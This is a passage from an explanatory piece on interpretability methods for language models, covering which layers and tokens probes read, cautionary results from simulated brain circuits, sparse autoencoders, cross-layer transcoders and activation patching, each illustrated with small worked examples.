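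Using more layers didn't always help, either. The average on reasoning tasks was 75.6 percent when the two position readers used six layers from the middle third of the model, and 74.0 percent when they used all 32. On factual tasks, using all the layers worked best. The movement reader covered every layer in both cases, so this doesn't show that six layers alone would have been enough.

### One token or all of them

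Many probes read only the last token, since attention can carry information to it from all the earlier ones. Damirchi and colleagues tested what this leaves out by restricting their movement reader to the last token at every layer. After training on ARC-Challenge, its average on the other benchmarks fell from 79.3 to 73.7 percent, but after training on ARC-Easy it fell only from 76.3 to 76.1. Keeping every token but only the middle layer lowered the averages further, to 70.4 and 70.8 percent respectively.

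Giving a simple probe more tokens can lower its accuracy. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a linear probe on the last token chose the right answer to 68.6 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions. Pooling the states of all the answer's tokens lowered this by 0.9 points. It also made the answer's wording easier to recover from the pooled vector, so a probe had more surface detail to fit.

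How a method combines the tokens probably matters. If a clue adds 1 to one entry of a single token's vector, averaging over 20 tokens reduces that addition to 0.05. A network that processes the tokens in order can keep the clue at full size and ignore the other 19 tokens. Storing more tokens therefore helps only if the method can distinguish between them.

Recording only the last token can also miss a step completely. In the Eiffel Tower example, "France" might appear on the word "Tower", and attention might then carry only "euro" to the end of the prompt. A record of all 32 layers at the last token would not contain "France". If the prompt has 20 tokens and "France" lasts for four layers on one of them, it is present in 4 of the 640 layer outputs. In models with hidden reasoning steps, recording one state for each visible token can skip whole forward passes.

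### What simulated brain circuits show

Nobody has an independent account of how a large language model reaches its answers, so it is hard to tell when a partial record has led to the wrong explanation. Neuroscientists have the same problem with real brains, but they can test their methods on simulated circuits whose workings they know.

Looking at the arrangement of a circuit's states but ignoring their order can cause errors. For example, two circuits might each pass through four states at the corners of a square, one going A, B, C, D and back to A, and the other going A, D, C, B and back to A. The states form the same square in both, so neither a plot of the states nor the distances between them would distinguish the two circuits.

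*Beyond geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for comparing circuits by how their states change over time, because circuits with similar geometry can have different dynamics. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one, in a way that is continuous in both directions, turns its motion into the other's.

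Missing neurons cause a different error. Qian and colleagues (2024) showed that a model fitted to only some of a simulated circuit's neurons can arrive at the wrong mechanism. Suppose a hidden neuron loses a tenth of its activity at every step, and a visible neuron copies what the hidden one was doing a step earlier. The visible neuron's activity goes 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A model with no hidden neuron fits this perfectly if its visible neuron retains 90 percent of its own activity at each step.

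The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the visible neuron's value. If it is set to zero at the second step, it returns to 0.81 at the third step in the true circuit, because the hidden neuron is still active, but stays at zero at every later step in the fitted model.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes an automated search for models that would reproduce the activity of a simulated zebrafish brain. In the true circuit, one group of neurons drives another. A model found without any information about the wiring mostly missed this and relied instead on false connections within the second group. When the researchers pushed the activity to an extreme and let it settle, this model oscillated in ways the true circuit did not. Another model, built with information about which connections existed between the two groups but not their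 strengths, recovered the pattern of strengths and followed the true activity closely.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that a reconstruction from a record of very few neurons can differ widely from the real dynamics, even when the true equations are known. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated nerve cell, and warns that even recovering the cell's hidden state does not establish that a model has found the cell's mechanism.

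Interpretability researchers have the model's weights, but if they fit patterns to activations from a few layers without using those weights, their results can be wrong in the same way as the first zebrafish model.

### When a complete record still does not explain

Some interpretability researchers argue that even a complete record may not explain a model. Activations can contain structure that the model never uses, and analyzing activations alone cannot show which parts matter.

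Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number x. It can do this with two neurons. One outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The MLP then adds the two. For an input of 3 the neurons are (3, 0), and for −3 they are (0, 3), so the output is 3 both times. A probe on the two neurons could tell positive from negative inputs with perfect accuracy, though the MLP's output contains no information about the sign.

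SAEs can also divide information differently from the model. Suppose the model represents each of the words "was", "were", "is" and "are" as a vector for singular or plural plus a vector for past or present. An SAE could learn these four vectors as features and use two for each word, or it could learn one feature per word and use only one at a time. Because training favours using few features at once, the SAE would tend to learn one per word. If later layers use number and tense separately, the SAE's features would hide how the model works. The activations alone can't reveal this, because they are the same however later layers use them.

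Defenders of SAEs can reply that a readable description is valuable even if it doesn't match the model's own divisions. Someone who knows the effects of the "was" and "is" features can combine them to find the effect of the singular. This works well in a small example, but with tens of thousands of features, the right combinations may be hard to find, and a simple computation could look like a complicated set of interactions.

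The missing information is in the weights. In the two-neuron example, the weights that follow the neurons are both 1, which shows that only the sum of their outputs matters.

### Tools that span several layers

A transcoder uses some of this information. It takes in the vector an MLP receives, activates a few features, and predicts the vector the MLP produces. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the MLPs in a model together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to trace the steps between prompts and answers.

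In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose that the MLP in layer 12 turns "France" into "euro". A good cross-layer transcoder has to predict what that MLP adds, so it would need some feature that responds to "France". Someone comparing only layers 8 and 16 would have no reason to look for that feature.

Cross-layer transcoders take the attention weights from the original run as given, so they can follow information from one token to another but cannot show why the model attended where it did. Their predictions are also imperfect, so researchers add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, to make the imitation match the real model on a particular prompt. These terms have no interpretation and can noticeably influence the answer.

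Another approach is to describe several layers with a single set of active features. Lawson and colleagues tried this by joining the vectors from every layer into one long vector before training their SAE. This might suit a concept that the model spreads over several layers, but they abandoned it because each feature then has a single activation for all the layers, which doesn't show at which layer the feature appears. The method would have hidden their main finding, that the layer where a feature is active changes from token to token.

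### Changing activations instead of only reading them

Researchers can test whether a model uses a vector by changing the vector and running the remaining layers. If someone subtracts "France" after layer 11 and "euro" no longer appears, the model was relying on "France". The same test on the two neurons would show that exchanging (3, 0) for (0, 3) has no effect on the output, so the output doesn't depend on the sign that the probe found.

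Activation patching, a common intervention, copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Someone with records only at layers 8 and 16 could copy the layer 8 state from a prompt about Tokyo Tower into a run that would otherwise answer "euro", and see the answer change to "yen". This would show that the answer depends on something in that state, but not that the model used "France" or "Japan" as an intermediate step.

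A successful intervention can still mislead researchers about which part of the model normally produces a behavior. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing one part of an activation can have exactly the intended effect by a route the model does not normally use.

Suppose a network turns its input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is always x and comes from the third number. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). A researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches only the average of the first two numbers, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5, its value for an input of 5. She does this by adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if she had found where the network stores its answer, even though the first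 number never affects the output and the second is always zero in normal use.

A failed intervention can also mislead. If the model switches to a second route from the tower to the currency when "France" is removed, the answer will stay the same even though the model normally uses "France".

Intervening everywhere also takes a lot of compute. For a 32-layer model and a 1,000-token prompt, testing every residual-stream state separately means rerunning the rest of the model 64,000 times. Gradients can estimate all the effects from one forward and one backward pass, but they describe the effect of very small changes, and removing a whole vector may not be a small change.
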